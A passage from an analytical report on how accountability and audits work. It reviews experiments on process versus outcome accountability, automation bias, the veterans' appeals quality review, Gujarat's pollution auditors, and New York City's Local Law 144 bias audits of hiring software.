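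The type of task also seems to matter. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people estimated a quantity from several cues. In "elemental" tasks, each cue adds a fixed amount to the answer, much as a claimant's wages and rental income add up to a total. In "configural" tasks, the effect of one cue depends on another, as when savings count against a claimant only below a certain age. Process accountability produced better judgments than outcome accountability in the elemental tasks but not in the configural ones. De Langhe and colleagues argue that process accountability helps people who work out how much each cue counts and add up the amounts, but not people who compare a new case with cases they remember.

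Software already adds up weighted cues without getting tired or distracted, so the tasks in which process accountability helped people are among the easiest to automate. Once those tasks are automated, process accountability could help only by improving the work of the people who design or check the software.

Hoffmann and colleagues included a control group, which most of the earlier comparisons lacked. Their participants used the legs, antennae, wings and spots of cartoon bugs to estimate how poisonous the bugs were on a scale from 0 to 50. Everyone made 250 practice judgments and saw the correct answer after each. One group also had to explain 20 randomly chosen practice judgments well enough for another person to reproduce them. All participants then judged new bugs without feedback.

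In the configural version, with 144 participants, the average error was 6.2 points for people who had given explanations and 5.5 for the control group. In the elemental version, with 110 participants, the averages were 6.2 and 5.8. Neither difference was convincing evidence of an effect. For the elemental task, where explanations should have helped most, the results were about 11 times more probable if explaining made no difference than if it improved accuracy. People were slightly less confident just after explaining, but they didn't change how they judged.

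The quality of the explanations was also almost unrelated to accuracy, with correlations of −0.03 and 0.16. The explanations were meant to be reproducible, which is one of the properties Kroll and colleagues ask of an automated decision, but an auditor who graded them would have learned very little about who judged well.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that outcome accountability may have made people perform worse in the earlier studies, so process accountability looked helpful only by comparison. But their own control group also had some outcome accountability, because everyone could earn a bonus for accurate answers. Twenty explanations in 250 judgments may also have been too few to change anyone's habits.

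### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Laboratory sessions are too short to show whether people learn from being held accountable. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, ran a longer experiment from August 2014 to June 2015. Its 1,850 participants were mostly highly educated volunteers, and 39% had taken part the year before. They could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before January 2015. They gave probabilities, could write comments to justify them, and could update both until the outcome was known.

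The team gave everyone in the three main groups 90 minutes of training in good forecasting practice, such as looking up how often similar events had happened before. It then randomly assigned them to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. The outcome group was judged only on accuracy. The process group received a score from 0 to 100 for how they made their forecasts, and the hybrid group was judged equally on accuracy and process.

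The process score had more evidence behind it than most auditors have for their checklists. Half of it came from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years: how often people updated their forecasts, and how many links they cited, news stories they opened and substantial comments they wrote. For the other half, separate trained forecasters rated the comments for usefulness and for how well they applied the training.

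The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance of happening and a 25% chance of not happening, and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who always says 50% on questions with two possible outcomes scores 0.5. The table gives the score for each group's pooled forecast, which is the average of its members' probabilities, and how often reading a comment led someone to change their own forecast.

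| Group | Brier score of pooled forecast (lower is better) | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome accountability | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid accountability | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process accountability | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| No accountability | 0.41 | – |

The process group was less accurate than the outcome group by 0.23 standard deviations and less accurate than the hybrid group by 0.15, both small effects. If every question had two possible answers, a forecaster who always gave the correct answer a 63% probability would score about as well as the outcome group, and one who always gave it 59% would match the process group.

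The gap between no accountability and outcome accountability was larger, at 0.49 standard deviations, but the evidence for it is weaker. The team recruited the unaccountable forecasters separately, through media coverage of the tournament, and gave them no training. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, because trained and untrained forecasters under outcome accountability scored almost the same (0.28 and 0.27), but differences between the people who signed up might. Process accountability also beat no accountability, 0.33 to 0.41, which is encouraging for procedural checks, but this comparison was not randomised either.

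The researchers had expected process accountability to help at first, while people were still learning, and outcome accountability to work better later. Individual forecasters in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, and the outcome group did better on later ones. The hybrid group was about as accurate as the outcome group throughout. Over the whole season, individuals in the process and outcome groups differed by an average of only 0.018 on the Brier score, and the difference was not statistically significant on a second measure of accuracy. The outcome group's advantage was clearer in the pooled forecasts.

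The outcome group may have done better because people who must answer for results try different methods and keep those that work. But its advantage may also be partly due to faster and clearer feedback. The outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month, whenever a question closed. The process group received scores once a month, and for the first three months it got examples of good comments instead of ratings of its own. *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, the appendix to the experiment, also reproduces a letter to the process group that opens with a statement that they will be judged on the "accuracy of your forecasts". This looks like a copying mistake. If the letter was sent in that form, it would have made the two groups more alike, and the experiment may understate the difference between them.

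The appendix also reports a test for "ritualistic box checking". Forecasters could tick boxes to report which parts of the training they had applied. If the process group had ticked boxes without doing the work, its ticks should have had no relation to accuracy. In all three groups, people who reported using more of the training forecast better, and the relationship was about equally strong in each. This counts against the crude form of box-ticking, in which people report work they haven't done. The test is mild, though, because nobody could gain by ticking. The ticks did not enter the process score and the raters could not see them, although some forecasters may have thought that ticking helped, since they didn't know the exact formula.

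The results for the comments, which did count, are less reassuring. Across individuals, higher ratings went with better accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.27. Yet the process group earned higher ratings than the outcome group, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and forecast less accurately. A regulator therefore could not rely on the correlation to show that rewarding well-rated comments would improve forecasts. According to *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, almost all of the ratings gap came from longer comments that applied more of the training, and it fell to 0.01 once the analysis allowed for length and use of the training. This is close to the causal version of Goodhart's law, in which rewarding a measure raises it without a matching gain in the goal. The comments weren't fake, though, and the process group did not necessarily forecast worse than it would have with no accountability.

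The write-ups did help other people. Readers changed their forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading a comment from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. These changes made their forecasts more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group the writer belonged to. Similarly, a benefits official's careful notes might do little to improve her own decision but still help the colleague who takes over the file or the tribunal that hears the appeal. A study that measured only the writer's accuracy would miss this benefit.

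### People who work with an automated aid

None of those participants had software telling them what to decide. Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking the evidence, studies a situation closer to that of an official who reviews automated refusals. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task, following a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do.

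The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who worked without it. On six other occasions the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these recommendations, although the researchers had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid sometimes wrong. They still gave more correct responses overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for students without the aid. An aid like this can raise the share of correct decisions while making people worse at catching its mistakes, and catching them is the main reason for having a human reviewer.

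Holding people accountable sometimes reduces automation bias. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less of it among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance. In *Automation bias*, a flight simulator study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so an auditor can't conclude from this correlation that making careless pilots feel accountable would make them more careful.

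Other experiments are just as mixed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports on 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but accountability eliminated the difference. But BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment with 93 participants in which stressing the user's responsibility for the final decision didn't help, while showing several separate ratings of each candidate instead of one overall score did. Separate ratings give a reviewer something to check, which a warning doesn't. Even if a benefits official feels responsible for a decision, she can't find the division by twelve when she sees only "income above limit".

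The largest set of experiments supports one kind of procedural duty, the duty to check an AI's output. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six studies, with 1,370 participants, of people who used AI-generated material at work. People who were less accountable for monitoring the AI's output were more complacent about it and more likely to confirm false material. Complex tasks and heavy workloads made this worse. Accountability for results weakened the link between complacency and the tendency to act on the AI's mistakes, so it seems to limit the damage when people neglect to check.

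Outcome accountability could also lead reviewers to interfere too much. Patil and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which people who were held accountable for their accuracy were less likely to follow a statistical rule the researchers gave them, and looked for something better. Whether that improves decisions depends on how good the rule is. An official who can tell when the software is wrong should override it more often, but one who can't will replace some correct decisions with her own mistakes.

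### From judged reasoning to a checked form

Most laboratory studies of process accountability probably make procedure-only audits look better than they are. Patil and colleagues observe that participants usually didn't know what their evaluators considered a good procedure. They therefore had to prepare for any objection, and thinking through objections tends to improve a judgment. Organisations, however, usually have accepted procedures, and staff can protect themselves by following even poor ones.

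People may also adapt to what a known audience likes. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers in a simulated advertising meeting, describes "policy bolstering", in which people who have to justify themselves favour the style of decision their colleagues prefer. Managers who answer to analysts lean towards numbers, while those who answer to creative staff lean towards personal judgment. By the same logic, a deployer audited against a checklist would probably favour whatever is on it.

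The tournament avoided some of these problems. Forecasters knew the guidelines but not the exact scoring formula, and human readers judged whether their comments were useful, so nobody could get a high score by submitting a blank template. An auditor who only confirms that an impact assessment exists demands much less, and none of these experiments tested such a weak requirement.

The experiments therefore don't support a general case for or against procedure. The tournament's process group did worse than people held accountable for results, but no randomised comparison shows that it did worse than people who weren't held accountable at all. The hybrid group's record suggests that a duty to explain reduces accuracy only slightly when people are also accountable for results.

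## Field experiments on reviewers and auditors

The volunteers in those experiments had no career or client to protect. Two field studies tested checks on people who did: judges who decide veterans' disability claims in the United States, and environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Neither study involved automated decisions, but both used random selection, and in both the researchers could compare the checker's verdict with an independent one.

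### A random review of veterans' appeals

A veteran who disagrees with a decision about disability compensation can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. About 90 judges there used to decide some 50,000 cases a year. A veteran who loses again can go to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of the department. The court occasionally reverses a decision, but far more often remands the case, sending it back for the Board to reconsider.

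In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme to measure the accuracy of its decisions and to reduce remands. Full-time attorneys read a random 5 to 10% of draft opinions before the Board issued them. If they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so that the judge could correct the draft. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the programme worked, using the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016.

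The Board chose drafts for review at random, so reviewed and unreviewed drafts were equally difficult on average and came from the same judges. If it had instead sent its attorneys the drafts it was most worried about, the court might have remanded reviewed decisions more often than others even if the review had improved them. With random selection, any later difference between the two groups must come from the review or from chance, and chance plays a small part with so many cases. For example, if the attorneys reviewed 30,000 drafts (5% of the total) and the court remanded 6% of the unreviewed decisions, the rate for reviewed decisions would usually fall between 5.7% and 6.3% if the review had no effect. Even a modest improvement would therefore have been visible.

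Ho and colleagues found no appreciable effect on appeals or remands. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion article by two of the researchers for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, adds that veterans were about as likely to appeal a decision the attorneys had passed as error-free as one the attorneys had never seen.

### What the attorneys counted as an error

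The attorneys looked for legal errors, including inadequate explanations, inaccurate documentation and breaches of due process. The review was only partly procedural because the attorneys had to apply the law to the draft, though they did not decide the claim from scratch.

The attorneys also used a narrow definition of error. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda 2023), testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, describes a more recent version of the review. The attorneys followed checklists and counted only errors that the Board considered "undebatable". Most of the team and its chief had to agree before anyone sent the judge a memorandum. The errors ranged from poor customer service and missed procedural steps to mistakes of fact or law that had clearly changed the outcome. The Board counted a draft with none of these errors as accurate.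 *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray 2021) notes that the Board defines an accurate opinion as one that is "deficiency free".

The Board has to explain its findings, and the court sends cases back mostly because the explanation is inadequate, which is a more debatable kind of error. Inadequate explanations made up about three quarters of the reasons for remand in the Board's own records. According to SIEPR's article, the attorneys identified them in the same decisions at one sixth of the court's rate.

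### Two rates with different denominators

The Board's reported accuracy looks very different from its record in court.

| Figure | Cases it covers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy the Board reported for more than a decade | Random sample of drafts | 91–95% |
| Accuracy the Board reported for 2022, under its newer appeals system | 1,779 randomly sampled drafts, 144 of them with errors | 91.9% |
| Decisions the court sent back at least in part, 2019–2022 | Decisions that veterans appealed | Over 80% |
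| Decisions the court sent back although the attorneys had found no error | Appealed decisions in the study by Ho and colleagues | About 75% |

The 92% accuracy rate covers all of the Board's decisions, while the court's 80% rate of sending decisions back covers only those that veterans appealed, so the court's rate does not disprove the accuracy rate. In its reply to the GAO, the Board said that veterans leave over 92% of its decisions unappealed. If they appeal 8 in every 100 and the court sends back 80% of those, about 6 in 100 decisions come back, which is close to the 8 in 100 in which the Board's own attorneys found an error.

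The cases that the attorneys passed are better evidence against the accuracy rate. Veterans appealed these decisions about as often as unreviewed ones, and the court sent back three quarters of those appealed. The share sent back among all appealed decisions is only slightly higher, though that figure comes from later years. Both rates should have been lower for the passed decisions if the attorneys had been finding the errors that matter to the court. As with the benefits agency's case files, a pass therefore revealed almost nothing, in this case about how the decision would fare in court.

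Neither rate measures how many veterans got the wrong answer. Some who lost had a good case but no lawyer, and Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that appealed cases can be a misleading sample. A remand requires the Board to look at a case again but doesn't establish that the veteran was entitled to the money. By the Board's count, the court reverses one or two dozen decisions a year out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. The study therefore tested whether review made decisions more likely to satisfy a court, which is related to whether they were correct but doesn't establish it.

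### Why the review had no effect

Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme was probably ineffective by design because its two aims conflicted. When an attorney flagged a weak explanation, the judge had a chance to repair it, but the accuracy rate fell. The Board had reasons to keep that rate high, since it cited the figure in annual reports and at congressional hearings. SIEPR's news article about the study, *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, adds that performance measures affected the Board's funding. The department's general counsel questioned the accuracy rate as early as 2010 because the court sent back so many cases, but the Board kept publishing it. David Ames, a co-author of the study who once ran the review office, said that his attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number". He had inside knowledge of the programme, but he was also criticising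 an office he had left.

Board officials told the GAO that the attorneys had to respect the judges' discretion, which is a reasonable requirement for people reviewing a judge's work. That deference alone could have produced the narrow definition of error, even if nobody cared about the published figure. It does not explain why the Board presented the result to Congress as a measure of accuracy.

The judges may have ignored the memoranda. They were free to, and Curda found that the Board did not track whether they made the corrections. Judges formally disputed an error only about once a month, but they may still have changed little in their drafts. Even if they had corrected every flagged draft, they might have prevented few remands. Suppose the attorneys flag 8 of every 100 drafts, the court would otherwise send back 6 of the 100, and flagged drafts are no more likely than the rest to be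 sent back. Fixing every flagged draft completely would then prevent about half a remand per 100 decisions.

The Board's defence is that the court is unpredictable. The law does not define an adequate explanation, and most remands come from an agreement between the veteran's lawyer and the department's lawyers, without a judge examining the case. If remands were close to random, no review could reduce them. The defence has some support. According to the summary of GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), the department acknowledged that equally competent adjudicators could often reach different decisions on the same evidence. But court officials told the GAO that the agreements generally involve an admission that the department made a factual or legal error, or that it needs more information. The Board has also learned from remands when it tried. In 2017 it analysed those in one type of disability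 case and then trained its judges to handle such cases differently.

Workload is a weaker explanation for why the review made no difference. A judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, each typically with thousands of pages of exhibits, which could easily cause mistakes. But the reviewed and unreviewed drafts came from the same busy judges, so workload could explain the result only if the judges had no time to act on the memoranda.

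There is strong evidence that the attorneys missed most of what the court objected to, but weaker evidence that the Board kept the definition narrow to protect its accuracy rate. By 2023 officials were telling the GAO that reducing remands was not their goal, although it had been one of the programme's original aims. This fits Ho and colleagues' explanation, but officials might have said the same if they had given up on influencing the court.

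The study also could not measure any benefit that reached all cases. Judges who knew that the Board might pick any draft for review may have taken more care with every draft, and they may have applied what they learned from one memorandum to later cases. Both effects would have improved reviewed and unreviewed decisions alike, so comparing the two groups would not reveal them. Most of the judges and attorneys in the GAO's discussion groups found the feedback and training generally helpful. Ho and colleagues showed that reviewing a particular draft did not help that draft, but their results do not establish that the Board would have decided just as well without a review programme.

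A memorandum at the Board fixed one draft at most, whereas one correction to the benefits agency's software would fix all 200 false refusals. But the error has to be on the reviewer's list of errors to look for, and a reviewer who checks letters for undebatable legal errors might never look at how the software calculated the income. An agency that publishes its own accuracy rate has the same reason as the Board to keep that list short, whether people or software make the decisions.

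### Auditors chosen and paid by the polluter

The Board's attorneys checked how judges had written and reasoned their decisions, whereas environmental auditors in Gujarat measure a result, the pollution in a factory's smoke and wastewater. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private audit firm every year and send its report to the state's pollution regulator. The auditors visit in three seasons, take samples and compare them with legal limits.

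Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, despite the rules' many safeguards for the quality of these audits. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports.

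Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so some auditors were presumably writing down readings they had never taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

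- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit.

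The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges made repeat visits to a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the two groups.

Auditors working under the old arrangement reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. A reading just below the limit let the plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. The table combines all the pollutants, and its figures for the new arrangement are calculated from the estimates that Duflo and colleagues report.

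| Readings within the legal limit | Plant chooses and pays | Assigned auditor, central pay, repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat check | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants they were assigned to than at the plants that had hired them. The main explanation therefore can't be that more honest firms took over the work. Certificates and degrees can't explain the drop either, since the same rules applied to both groups.

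About six months after the last audit visits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions again. Plants under the new arrangement polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. For one common measure of organic pollution in wastewater, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely high readings at plants outside the new arrangement also contributed to the estimate, and capping them lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

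The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The way the regulator responded to violations probably explains why plants cut their emissions without coming into compliance. Over 70% of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's utilities, compared with fewer than 10% of its responses to readings up to one and a half times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest report, and plants slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money to get under it. An honest audit of the benefits agency could have a similarly limited effect if nobody would penalise the agency for a 20% error rate or make it repay the claimants.

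Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because an auditor with higher pay and no repeat checks could pocket the money, and repeat checks alone would still leave plants looking for a lenient auditor. Reported pollution fell during the first year and jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had its own effect, but this comparison is over time and not randomised. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with auditors if it had gone on longer.

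### What is checked and who controls the checker

The Gujarat audits measured results from the beginning, yet auditors still falsified their reports while the plants they audited chose and paid them. Auditors in both halves of the experiment measured the same pollutants with the same methods, so a change in what they checked can't explain why false reports fell. A report can therefore be misleading because of what the audit examines or, separately, because of who controls the auditor.

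The benefits agency could get a favorable report because the auditor wants to keep its business or because the audit checks only procedure. If the agency hired an auditor to recalculate 100 refusals, the auditor might find 20 errors but report only 4 to help win the contract again next year. If a regulator sent an auditor who had nothing to gain from the agency but checked only the letters, the auditor would truthfully report that every letter was complete, even if some refusals were wrong. Avoiding both problems requires an independent auditor who tests the decisions. In the multitask model, too, an outcome audit can increase effort on accuracy only if the auditor reports the incorrect decisions.

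Both causes may have contributed at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where the attorneys used a narrow definition of error and worked for the organisation whose accuracy they were measuring. Ho and colleagues could not tell how much each cause contributed, because the reviewed and unreviewed drafts they compared were produced under the same rules and employer.

Laws on AI audits only partly remove the auditor's incentive to be lenient. Illinois's SB 315 forbids a developer to make the auditor's fee depend on the result, but the developer still hires the auditor and could reward leniency by hiring the same firm again, as a plant in Gujarat could. Internal control under the EU's AI Act involves no outside auditor. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

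Repeat checks would be easier to apply to some automated decisions than to others. They worked in Gujarat because a second team could take the same reading with the same equipment a few days later, so a large gap between the readings was good evidence that the first auditor had been careless or dishonest. A large gap between two checks of a fruit picker's monthly income would be similar evidence. But honest auditors can disagree about whether a claimant is unable to work, so a regulator who cut an auditor's pay for every disagreement would punish some of them for their judgement.

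## Audits of hiring tools, DNA software and online platforms

Rules in New York City, American forensic science and the European Union now call for audits of software, which the checks on veterans' judges and Gujarat factories did not examine. Several groups of researchers have read the resulting reports, which show what the auditors tested and left out, but not how employers, laboratories and platforms would have acted without an audit.

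### What New York makes employers publish

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that replaces an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion, or "substantially assists" it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify applicants. DCWP set 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement.

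An independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Under American regulators' "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, though it does not prove illegal discrimination.

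Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool produces a ratio of 0.30 can comply by publishing that figure and notifying applicants. It might lose a discrimination case under another law, but Local Law 144 doesn't oblige it to repair or replace the tool. The idea is that applicants will avoid employers with bad figures, who will then look for fairer software, but this can only happen if applicants can find the figures.

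### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its software. It might still be looking for an auditor, or be withholding an audit because the figures could cause legal trouble. It might also have emailed its notices to applicants, or put the documents on a page that the students didn't find. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, and Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

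The law's definition of a hiring tool makes this worse, because it covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same model on similar applicants while only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the software. A company could avoid the audit by writing in its hiring policy that the software's score and the interview have equal weight, while its recruiters keep following the score. That would be symbolic compliance, in which an employer appears to comply on paper without changing what it does. Wright and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that some employers will look for legal ways to avoid the law, but they could not observe how many did.

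Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. The highest fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.60 would help the plaintiffs. Employers with good figures risk less by publishing, so the published audits probably make hiring software look fairer than it is, although nobody can measure by how much without seeing the unpublished ones.

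### What the regulator found, and what its auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases when they examined the same 32.

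Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Both work for DCI Consulting, a firm that carries out bias audits. DCWP declined to commit to investigating the 17 fully, so the true number of violations is unknown. Even if only five were real, DCWP would have found no more than one in five.

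According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller blamed the weak reviews partly on DCWP's failure to use its formal enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. This is a point in favour of procedure, because an official who has to work through every requirement is more likely to notice, for example, that an auditor has a financial tie to the employer.

The choice of companies also limited what DCWP could find. Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had published lists of companies with posted audits, and the 32 names came from those lists. DCWP could therefore find poor audits, but not employers that used a hiring tool and published nothing.

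DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. In the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's then head told a City Council committee that it had not received a significant number. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint line and found that 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if the line worked, applicants would rarely know whether an employer gives a score enough weight to fall under the law. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply, although DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

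Mayuga said DCWP had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the task. After the Comptroller's report, DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency has that power and rarely uses it.

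DCWP has since gained a new commissioner and more money. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and to create a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. That could supply the expertise Mayuga said was missing. According to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), DCWP and two other city agencies announced on 1 October 2026 that a company cannot escape responsibility for a violation by blaming an algorithm. WilmerHale mentions Local Law 144 among the laws DCWP enforces, but the agency's record settlement that autumn, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay. More staff will not settle which tools the law covers, because employers still make that judgement first.

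### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024. The city keeps no central list, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

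This is compatible with an earlier result that seems to contradict it. In 13 reports that Wright and colleagues had collected, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. That figure is a share of single ratios, while the 53% is a share of whole audits, each of which contains many ratios. About 15 of the 386 ratios were not above 0.8, which is enough for every report to contain at least one.

The same arithmetic works for a typical audit. A full set has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each has a 4% chance of being low, independently of the others, the chance that an audit contains at least one low ratio is

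1 − 0.96²³ = 0.61

Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. If this leaves 18 ratios instead of 23, the chance is 52%. But low ratios probably cluster in the same audits, and the two studies covered different sets of reports, so the close match with 53% is partly luck. The calculation shows only that both findings can be true.

A low ratio can also arise by chance. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants regardless of race, and one group has only 50 members. About 6% of the time, the tool will select 19 or fewer of them, which puts the group's ratio below 0.8. Such chance results are more likely with small groups, as they were with the small samples in Burnat and Davidson's simulation. One low ratio is therefore a reason to examine the tool more closely, though the law doesn't require anyone to do so.

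High ratios can be just as uninformative. The law lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant result, and 16% of the reports relied on it. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which applicants' scores came from a random-number function. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so such an audit would give even a biased tool good ratios. In other test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and the remaining 9% did not make clear what they used.

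When an audit uses real records, the auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Employers set their own cut-off scores, so a tool may treat two groups equally at one company and very differently at another. Gerchick and colleagues think reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably contained results from the same analyses of tools made by the vendor HireVue. Lawful pooling could explain this, but an applicant to one of these companies can't tell how that company's own use of the tool affects people like her.

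Some of the prescribed statistics also don't reflect how employers use the software. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 in each group score above the median. The published ratio between the two groups' shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people and 15 of them are men, the interview rate for women is a third of the rate for men. The auditor has followed the rule, but the published ratio doesn't show this difference.

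Basic mistakes were also common. The law requires auditors to calculate impact ratios by dividing by the highest selection rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had excluded some group when choosing the highest rate. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose.

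Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew confident conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features. One auditor recorded whether each tool had "passed" various standards, even when it had no data on the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor recorded a failure. Critics call this audit washing, which means using a weak audit to make an unproven system seem credible.

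Auditors themselves have raised some of these concerns. Groves and colleagues interviewed firms that offer Local Law 144 audits, and Gerchick and colleagues summarise the findings. The auditors had trouble obtaining the data they needed. They also worried that the law was vague enough for a dishonest company to choose the most flattering data or comply in name only. An employer usually rents its software from a vendor, so both the employer and the auditor it hires may lack access to the software's inner workings.

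### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. People may prefer not to answer, so these gaps aren't necessarily anyone's fault. The law lets the auditor leave these applicants out of the ratios and report only how many there were. In several audits, applicants with missing details far outnumbered those whose details the auditor knew.

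Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing answers could matter. If the tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Both figures assume that every unknown applicant belongs to the group. The lower figure assumes that the tool rejected all of these applicants, and the upper figure assumes that it selected them all. Dividing each figure by the highest selection rate of any group gives a range for the impact ratio.

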